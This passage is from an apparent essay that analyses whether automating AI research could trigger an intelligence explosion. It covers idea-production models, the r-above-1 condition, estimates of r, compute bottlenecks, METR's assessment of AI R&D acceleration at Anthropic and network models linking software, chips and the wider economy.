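| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Lucky and unlucky waits average out over many small discoveries, but when there are only a few large ones, a long wait for the first can delay everything that follows. The uncertainty also doesn't shrink relative to the time left as the singularity approaches. If each discovery doubles efficiency, the expected time left is always about 4.2 times the expected wait for the next discovery, with the same percentage error.

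The size of discoveries also determines how much warning an observer would get. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who knows the initial pace and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. If each discovery raises efficiency by 1%, this observer can tell acceleration from steady growth, with a 5% chance of error, after an average of 6.6 months, which leaves about ten months of warning. If each discovery doubles efficiency, the test takes about 17 months and leaves less than two months. Real observers would do worse, since they know neither the initial pace nor the strength of the acceleration in advance.

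Uncertainty about r widens the range of possible explosion dates much further, because an r barely above 1 puts the explosion extremely far away. Under one illustrative spread of values for r, half of the cases that explode do so within about 17 months, but 7% take more than ten years. The average waiting time among these cases is infinite, even though all of them eventually explode.

A laboratory could slow the process by assigning some of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Keeping half of them on such work would delay the singularity in the example from 16.7 months to about 44, but would not prevent it. Preventing it would require the share to keep rising, to 47% by the time efficiency had grown tenfold and 85% by the time it had grown a thousandfold. Li and colleagues show that even then, progress in safety research could fall behind progress in AI.

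### How long each round takes

In the equations so far, a discovery improves the researchers at once. In practice, a laboratory has to train, test and deploy a new system before that system can do any research. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between discovery and use, and find that any delay, however short, prevents a finite-time singularity, whatever the value of r.

Suppose it takes three months before a discovery can be used to build better AI researchers. The AI researchers at work during the next three months will then all be based on discoveries that already exist. The number of these researchers is finite, so they can make only finite progress, and the same is true of every later three-month period. The proof requires that no part of the feedback is instantaneous.

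Growth in the delayed model is still very fast. With r at 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If efficiency reached a thousand times its starting level, it would reach about a million times that level roughly six months later, and about a trillion times six months after that. The delay turns a Type II explosion into a Type I explosion, but this may make little practical difference before the model breaks down.

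Ord reaches a more general result by treating progress as a series of separate rounds, and he calls the duration of one round the generation time. A finite-time singularity requires that AI's ability eventually pass every finite level and that the durations of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total. The total is finite if each round takes half as long as the one before, but not if the rounds take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. That second pattern rules out a singularity however much AI improves in each round.

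How quickly generation times shrink therefore matters more than the size of the gains. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, only slightly less than in the previous example. Infinitely many rounds then take a finite time, about 100 years. Even if each round adds less than the one before, such as 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, ability still becomes infinite by that date. The ever shorter timescales on which Vinge claimed machines would improve are thus necessary but not sufficient for a finite-time singularity.

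Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Redesigning the software around a fixed model may take seconds, but it improves only a small part of the system. Better training methods take months to develop, and a new way of making chips may take decades. If generation times stopped falling at one week and each generation brought a 10% gain, efficiency would then rise about 140-fold every year. Ord expects growth to slow later, as the software approaches whatever limit applies to it.

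Rising growth rates are not evidence of a finite-time singularity. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and this pattern continued, growth would accelerate for ever but never reach infinity.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

When A measures efficiency, the model describes what Ord calls a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. The number of AI researchers keeps growing, but none of them has to be more intelligent than the first. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

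Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, and distinguishes progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much AI can produce per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do.

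Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and a laboratory has one team of human researchers. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, total research can never exceed 100 times what the team could do alone, however cheap AI becomes, because people still have to do the other 10%. If AI can do nearly every task but the laboratory's chips can do only as much work as 100 human teams, the limit is 101 times what the team could do alone. More capability would then only spread the same computing power over more tasks.

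Progress accelerates only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough. With hardware and the number of people fixed, the conditions are

λ × η > β  and  λ × μ / (1 − σ) > β

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. A 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If η is 1, the condition on efficiency is the earlier one that r must exceed 1. The condition on capability is easier to meet when σ is higher, because tasks that AI can't do then hold research back less.

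An explosion is possible in this model even though AI never becomes able to do every task. If the share of tasks left to people keeps halving, the limit they place on research keeps rising, and each halving quadruples it when σ is 0.5. Good's argument started from a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity, but Tadepalli's result shows that steady progress towards such a machine could be enough for an explosion. The model still omits Vinge's strong superhumanity, because people could do every task in it, though perhaps slowly.

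When Tadepalli drew the model's inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of draws. In this model, the cost of running AI is more likely to decide the outcome than what AI will be able to do, which is the subject of much of the public discussion.

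### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good grounds for expecting a runaway. He defines the hypothesis as a claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, and he sets aside weaker claims about economic growth. He disputes the assumption that rapid growth would continue for so long.

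Thorstad thinks that a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence, and that several facts count against it. Ideas get harder to find. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. AI researchers would not solve this, because the problems themselves get harder. Any process that is hard to speed up can delay the whole loop, and physical limits eventually stop every kind of growth. Finally, intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

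Thorstad then examines two defences of the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that whenever designers become more intelligent, their skill at building intelligent systems rises in proportion. If so, each generation of machines would improve on the last by at least as large a percentage as the previous generation did. Chalmers supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that the pattern would continue through many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. In terms of the idea production function, Chalmers assumes that r is at least 1, which is the point in dispute.

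In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom modelled the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort a given improvement requires. He assumed that the effort going in is proportional to the AI's intelligence and that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to it. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its own square, and in his example it becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom justified falling recalcitrance with Moore's Law, supposing that computing power had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad disputes this, citing research that found the effort needed to keep Moore's Law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

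Bostrom's assumption is equivalent to setting β to 0, as Romer did. Thorstad's reply repeats Jones's reason for rejecting that value. If recalcitrance were constant instead, β would be 1. If λ were also 1, r would be exactly 1 and growth would be exponential.

Thorstad is right that neither defence establishes a runaway, but his evidence does not rule one out. It shows that β is positive, whereas a runaway requires only that β be smaller than λ. In his example of computer chips, research effort doubled about four times from 1971 to 2014. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period, which implies an r of about 5. Each doubling required about 14% more effort than the last, so after ten doublings the next would need almost four times the original effort. If the number of researchers had doubled along with the number of transistors, it would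 have grown about a thousandfold over those ten doublings. Thorstad warns that even slightly diminishing returns have a large effect when compounded over many rounds, but the supply of automated researchers would compound as well.

Transistors are not intelligence, so this calculation does not show that r is above 1 for AI. It does show that falling research productivity can't settle the question without a measurement of r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues from evidence on software that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that links with other technologies and with the wider economy could also offset them. (By "explosive" they mean accelerating growth.)

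The objection that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power depends on how one measures intelligence. Thorstad cites work showing that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in the ratings of chess programs. Ord points out that these ratings are logarithms of a program's strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds. But without an agreed scale, it is unclear what "a thousand times as intelligent" would mean, which is a problem for believers in the singularity too. Models that define A as efficiency avoid this problem, because doubling the efficiency of software means, by definition, that the same hardware can run twice as many copies. These models therefore support a claim about the amount of research, but not one about minds far beyond the human level.

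Thorstad's doubt about how long rapid growth could last is harder to answer. The condition on r guarantees continued acceleration only if λ and β stay constant, and researchers can estimate them only from improvements made so far. As Ord notes, returns observed over a limited period cannot show whether a process will end in a singularity. An r above 1 today would be good evidence that automated research would accelerate at first, but much weaker evidence that it would still be accelerating after twenty more doublings.

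## Whether AI research now meets the condition

Most estimates of r for software lie between 0.8 and 2, and most of their uncertainty ranges include 1, the threshold above which automated research would accelerate. Nearly all the estimates cover years when people did the research, so economists have also begun to estimate how much each improvement in AI now speeds up the work that leads to the next one.

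### Comparing two growth rates

The simplest way to estimate r is to compare how fast a technology improves with how fast research effort grows. When growth is steady, technology grows λ/β times as fast as effort, so

r = λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

For AI, the technology is usually algorithmic efficiency, measured by the fall in computing power needed for a given result. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year and that the number of staff at leading laboratories doubles about 1.24 times a year, which gives an r of 1.07. The efficiency figure pools four estimates. The main one tracks how much computing power openly available models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science.

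Published figures for efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, so the 95% range for r runs from 0.45 to 2.52. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

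Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warned in *Estimating Idea Production* that dividing one growth rate by the other probably overstates returns substantially in computer chess, the field where they had the best data. They estimated r at 0.83 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), linear programming (a standard optimisation method) and SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions).

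In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill added an estimate for language models, measuring research effort by the number of people who publish in a field. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden started from the evidence on efficiency, raised the estimate because AI also gains new abilities, and lowered it because laboratories have limited computing power for experiments. Daniel Eth and Davidson made a similar adjustment for experiments. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports both results.

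| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
| | Reinforcement learning | – | 0.46–3.67 |
| | SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 |
| | Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | – | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
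| | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals. Ho and Whitfill's ranges, and those for the other four fields in the 2024 study, are 90% intervals. The two ranges involving Davidson rest partly on judgement. Only the ranges for SAT solvers and language models are entirely above 1.

Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration if people did nothing to slow them down. This is a reasonable summary of the table, though slightly lower than Davidson and Houlden's range would suggest. Spreading that range evenly on a logarithmic scale puts 58% of it above 1.

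Even an r modestly above 1 would matter a great deal. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates and assumed full automation, no fall in r and no other obstacle. Under these assumptions, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They hold the pace constant within each doubling, but if it rises continuously, the same figures give a tenfold pace after about 15 months.

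Chan and colleagues also explain why the true r could be higher or lower. Laboratories greatly increased their computing power while their algorithms improved, so the estimates may credit algorithms with gains that came from more computing power. But most estimates cover only a model's initial training and leave out later training and the tools that let a model act on its own, both of which have improved a lot. Counting authors could bias the result either way, depending on whether the excluded neighbouring fields grew faster or slower than the one in the study.

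Most of the estimates also measure the efficiency of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the efficiency of running one. Tadepalli's estimate comes closest to measuring the efficiency of running a model, but it relies on a short record from a few open models.

### Research also needs experiments

AI researchers must test their ideas, and the tests use a lot of computing power. A laboratory with millions of automated researchers might therefore make little more progress than one with thousands, because most would be waiting for chips.

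*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out how this changes the condition for a runaway. It assumes that AI fully replaces human researchers and that the number of chips stays fixed. Whether a runaway occurs then depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
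|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r > 1/(1 − γ) |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power in research. If γ is one half, r must exceed 2, which is higher than nearly all the central estimates. With an elasticity below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort, and progress can accelerate only if past discoveries make later ones easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed team of people could then cause an explosion.

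The elasticity estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages in those years. If computing power and labor are good substitutes, firms should have responded by using much more computing power per employee, and they did. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

The result reverses if experiments have to grow with the AI models. In a second version of the economic model, research depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its leading AI model. Each of these experiments became more expensive as AI models grew, even though computing power became cheaper. Better algorithms don't help, because they cut the cost of the experiment and of the leading model in the same proportion, and the laboratory then builds a more ambitious model. The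 estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and large experiments can't substitute for each other at all.

The data can't show which version is right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate so much. The second depends on how many large experiments each firm ran, and no such record exists. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went into final training runs and the rest into experiments, though it defined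 experiments broadly. The size of the ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both elasticities could be wrong.

The limit may also be looser than the second version implies. Researchers can already predict some full-scale results from very small trials. Chan and colleagues point out that further research might improve such predictions, which would let the same chips support more useful experiments. Researchers don't yet know whether small trials can replace large ones for the ideas that matter most.

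A related problem is that some algorithms are useful only in very large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that progress in initial training had multiplied efficiency by about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but by only 1.5 at small scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a much greater advantage over older designs when training uses more computing power.

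Cunningham and colleagues show what this could do to a runaway with an extreme case, in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is computing power for training. If T is fixed at 1,000, raising A from 10 to 1,000 raises capability a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million. Further improvements in A add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. An r estimated while T was growing would have given no warning of this.

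They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. With training compute growing four- or fivefold a year, they had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed supply. Automated researchers with a fixed supply would have reason to look for such methods, and might find them. The historical figures therefore probably overstate r for a world with fixed computing power, but nobody knows by how much.

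### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues asked how much each improvement in AI would have to raise research productivity to meet the condition. They measured AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

The calculation of the return to research uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. Laboratory staff and the supply of AI chips also roughly tripled, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. To relate efficiency to the score, the calculation assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. Across past models, multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, raised the score by about 6.5 points.

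One extra point therefore takes about 1/6.5, or 15%, more efficiency. With a return of 1, that takes 15% more research effort. The loop can sustain its own acceleration only if the extra point makes research at least 15% more productive in turn. If x is that gain in productivity, the condition is

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, or x > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

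Nobody has measured x directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a generous estimate from the record since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent alongside a model called Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies at that time had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point was worth

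ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. Sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply productivity by four, whereas 16 gains at the threshold would have multiplied it by nearly twelve.

The estimate is generous because it takes the staff's answers at face value and treats faster work on individual tasks as faster research. A twofold gain would have given only 4% a point. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought it provided little evidence about overall risk. METR cited the sample size, the wording of the questions and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity.

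But the threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when every kind of software improvement is counted. That would make the return to research 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the generous estimate would exceed it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found a return of 0.83 for chess, which would raise the threshold to about 19%. The conclusion that AI research had not reached self-sustaining acceleration is plausible, but it depends on which measure of efficiency one accepts.

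An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If so, the latest points are worth more than 9%, or at least more than the earlier ones, and the condition could be met before the average shows it.

### What AI now does in the laboratory

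In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's research AI performs. The company divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area.

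The increase is striking, but a 26% share does not by itself imply a large speedup. Suppose that a team spends 26% of its time on tasks that AI then completes instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. The team finishes its work only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead and makes it worthwhile to try things nobody had time for. It could be smaller if checking AI's work takes a lot of time. One weakness of the ratings, which the company acknowledges in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, is that AI systems helped to evaluate work that AI had done.

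A controlled test gives a better idea of the quality of AI's research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments, as opposed to how well it writes code, on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment, a separate coding agent carried it out, and the model decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent, and took the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

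Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing than the experts to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The best models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This matters for the compute objection because a researcher who gets the same result from half the computing has in effect doubled the supply of chips for experiments.

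However, although models have been reaching good answers much sooner, the quality of their final solutions has improved at a steady rate since 2023, doubling about every 14.6 months relative to the experts. The problems also have clear scores and quick results, and each experiment fits on a single chip. Choosing well among small experiments may help less if the most important ideas in AI have to be tested in runs on thousands of chips.

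In July 2026, Tom Cunningham and three colleagues at METR found a similar limit when they had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but gained almost nothing more after spending a few thousand dollars on a run. Returns diminished much more slowly for human contributors, whose labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

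These figures describe how much AI adds to research effort. They are not estimates of r, which is how much progress a given increase in effort produces. If AI multiplied research effort many times over but progress barely sped up, that would be evidence of a low r or of a bottleneck such as computing power.

### Has progress itself sped up?

Progress at Anthropic has sped up, according to the most detailed outside study so far. METR examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on the company's version of the Epoch index (95% range 1.5 to 2.8).

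Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. If training compute contributed no more than before, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Tadepalli uses 46% as software's share of earlier gains, on a different measure of ability. If that share also held for Anthropic's index, software progress would now be about three times as fast as before.

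This is stronger evidence of a working feedback loop than any count of tasks, because it measures the result. But it does not show that the loop can sustain itself. Staff, chips and spending on AI agents were all growing during the year, and the condition concerns what would happen if they stopped growing. Even with r below 1, automation can raise the pace severalfold before diminishing returns bring it down again, so a single doubling is consistent with either that path or a runaway.

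Earlier accelerations had other causes. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI's ability, and that two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method of training and using models had raised the pace, and it did not require AI to do research. METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later change, and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. It estimated an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times for well-defined tasks.

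Employees reported far larger gains, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the answers are taken literally, that doubling would pass the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and one person's faster work need not speed up the whole company. The gap between a twelvefold gain in individual productivity and a twofold gain in progress suggests that METR's caution is justified, or that much of the extra work goes into problems with steeply diminishing returns.

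Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

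Estimating r for automated research would require figures that laboratories don't publish. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask companies to track how they divide spending and computing power between people and machines, and how researchers spend their time. The most serious omission is the amount of computing that laboratories use to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. When people did nearly all the research, the number of staff was a tolerable measure of effort. Machines now do a growing part of the research, so effort, the denominator of r, has become harder to measure just as the numerator has begun to change.

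## Joining the loops: software, chips, research and investment

Estimates of r for software are so close to 1 that a small effect from outside software could determine whether automated research speeds up or slows down. Most of the reasoning behind this threshold assumes a fixed supply of chips. But AI can also help design better chips, and an economy that AI makes richer can afford more of them.

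Davidson and colleagues give the software loop even odds of sustaining acceleration by itself. They put the chance at about 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for the production of more chips alone. They think acceleration is more likely still when all three loops run together. There are then more chances for one of them to succeed, and loops that would each die out alone can keep one another going.

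### Two technologies that help each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. The simplest network has two technologies, software and hardware. The amount of AI labour depends on both, because efficient software runs more AI researchers on a fast chip than on a slow one.

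Suppose that AI does all the research in both fields, the number of chips is fixed, and r is 0.8 for software and 0.5 for hardware. In either field alone, the gains from a discovery would fade. If a discovery adds 10% to AI labour, software research alone adds a further 8%, then 6.4%, then 5.1%. With both fields at work, the same 10% leads to 8% better software and 5% better chips, so AI labour rises by about 13%, then 17%, then 22%. The gains grow because the two values of r sum to 1.3, which is more than 1.

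Diminishing returns are as strong as before, but they apply separately within each field. A better algorithm uses up an easy idea in software but none in chip design, yet it adds researchers to both fields.

### What higher output adds

The economic feedback loop works through spending. Higher output stopped leading to more workers after the demographic transition. But an economy whose output rises by 1% can buy 1% more chips, and if AI can do people's work, those chips add to the workforce. They also add to research effort if laboratories use some of them.

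This loop can work even if the new chips are no better than the old ones, since machines that replace workers can raise growth without doing any research. Trammell and Korinek think automating research would speed up the transformation, but they are less sure that it would be enough on its own.

The network model combines the economic loop with the technological ones in a single condition. Growth accelerates if

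fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: fY in producing output, fS in software research, fH in hardware research, and fA in the general research that raises TFP. Each β measures diminishing returns in the field with the same letter. With λ set to 1, the return to research, r, is 1/β. Labour's share of output is 1−α, or about two-thirds.

The four terms are easier to understand by supposing that AI labour rises by 1% and following the consequences.

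- Effort in software research rises by fS%, which eventually makes software fS/βS% more efficient.
- Effort in hardware research rises by fH%, which eventually makes chips fH/βH% better.
- Labour in production rises by fY%. Output at first rises by less, because labour is only one of the inputs. But some of the extra output goes into buildings and equipment, and once these have caught up, output is also fY% higher.
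- General technology improves by fA/βA%. Output rises by 1/(1−α) times as much, or 1.5 times, again because buildings and equipment catch up.

Better software and chips add to AI labour directly, and higher output adds to it by paying for more chips. If the four effects together exceed 1%, the next round is larger than the last, and growth accelerates until the shares or the returns change.

### How little automation the condition requires

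The network model uses a βS of about 1, a βH of 0.2 and a βA of 3.1. The software value corresponds to an r of 1, which is towards the cautious end of the published estimates. The other two come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results in several industries and in the American economy as a whole.

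Thorstad's example uses their data on chips, which imply an r of about 5, equivalent to a βH of 0.2. For the whole economy, βA is 3.1, so each time TFP doubles, sustaining the same growth rate takes 8.6 times as much research.

With these values, full automation contributes 1 through production, 1 through software research, 5 through hardware research and 0.48 through general research. If AI does the same share f of the tasks in all four areas, the sum is 7.48 × f, which passes 1 when f is just over 13%. If AI does research only on software and hardware, the sum is 6 × f and the threshold is 17%. With hardware research alone, the sum is 5 × f and the threshold is 20%.

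The table shows how these thresholds change if hardware research has less favourable returns.

| Where AI does the work | Threshold if βH = 0.2 | If βH = 0.5 | If βH = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 13% | 22% | 29% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Production only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
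| General research only | never | never | never |

At a threshold of 100%, full automation brings the sum to exactly 1, which gives steady rather than accelerating growth. The last row is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's doubt about automating research alone, since the sum would be only 0.48 even if AI did all general research.

The low thresholds thus come mostly from chips, since software research alone has to be fully automated just to reach the boundary. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026, but people were supervising the work and the figure covers a single company, so it doesn't count as full automation of 26% of all software research. If it did, it would contribute 0.26, and AI would also have to do about 15% of hardware research to reach the boundary.

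### How secure is the estimate for chips?

A β of 0.2 describes the number of transistors per chip, but the loop depends on how much AI labour a chip can supply. If useful performance had risen only with the square root of the transistor count, the same record would imply a β of 0.4, and the threshold for hardware research alone would double to 40%.

A more direct measure gives almost the same result as the original. In its own model, Epoch AI uses a return of 5.2 for hardware research, which corresponds to a β of 0.19. The estimate compares how much computing a dollar bought on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022 with growth in research spending. It is not wholly independent, because the spending data come from Bloom and colleagues.

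The larger uncertainty is whether such returns would last. If they did, fully automating hardware research would exceed the threshold fivefold, which would justify much more confidence than the 65% that Davidson and colleagues give to chip technology alone. Both records also come from decades in which manufacturers kept shrinking the same basic kind of transistor, which can't continue forever.

Chips also take time to make. Epoch AI cites a study of 635 chip plants in which the average time from the start of construction to production ranged from 1.6 to 2.2 years across regions. A laboratory can install better software on every chip it already owns, but it benefits from a better chip design only when someone builds the new chips.

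### A singularity in six years

In the network model's main simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and recent trends in AI set the initial pace. A finite-time singularity follows within six years. The sum in the condition is

0.05 + 1/1 + 0.05/0.2 + 0.05/(0.67 × 3.1) = 1.32

Software contributes 1 to the total, hardware 0.25, and production and general research together about 0.07. Software research alone would produce only steady exponential progress, so whether progress becomes faster than exponential depends on the small amounts of automation outside software.

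The algebra shows how this happens. When βS is 1 and AI does all the software research, the gain from extra researchers and the loss from harder problems cancel, so the growth rate of software depends only on the chips:

growth rate of software = constant × quality of chips × number of chips

Software would improve at a constant rate if the chips never changed, and at twice that rate if their combined quality and number doubled. Faster software progress then speeds up the 5% of chip research that AI does, which raises the growth rate of software again.

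The result holds if either of the two main estimates is changed, but not if both are. The sum falls to 1.12 if βH is 1 instead of 0.2, or if βH stays at 0.2 but software's r is 0.8, close to the estimate for computer chess. With both changes, the sum is 0.92 and growth does not run away. When the sum is above 1, the singularity comes later the closer the sum is to 1.

Six years is also a short time for chips to contribute to the feedback, because it allows only about three successive rounds of building chip plants. If every part of the feedback had a fixed delay, as in Li and colleagues' model, growth might still accelerate enormously, but output would never become infinite.

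The baseline also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the tasks in each sector. If AI does 20% of the tasks in hardware research, a thousandfold increase in AI labour then raises research effort fourfold, and a millionfold increase raises it sixteenfold, even though people still do the other 80% at their old pace. Adding AI labour to the same 20% of tasks can therefore raise research effort without limit.

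With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort could never exceed 1.56 times what the people could achieve without AI, however much AI labour the laboratory had and even if the people moved to the tasks that AI can't do. A fixed 20% could not sustain a runaway, so the thresholds in the table would no longer apply. The network model can still produce a runaway at this elasticity, but only if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

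This makes "13% automation" easy to misread. It means that the economy would run away if an eighth of the work could absorb unlimited AI labour and the rest did not hold it back, and few production processes meet those conditions. It does not imply that having AI do about an eighth of today's jobs would be enough.

### GATE: explosive growth without a singularity

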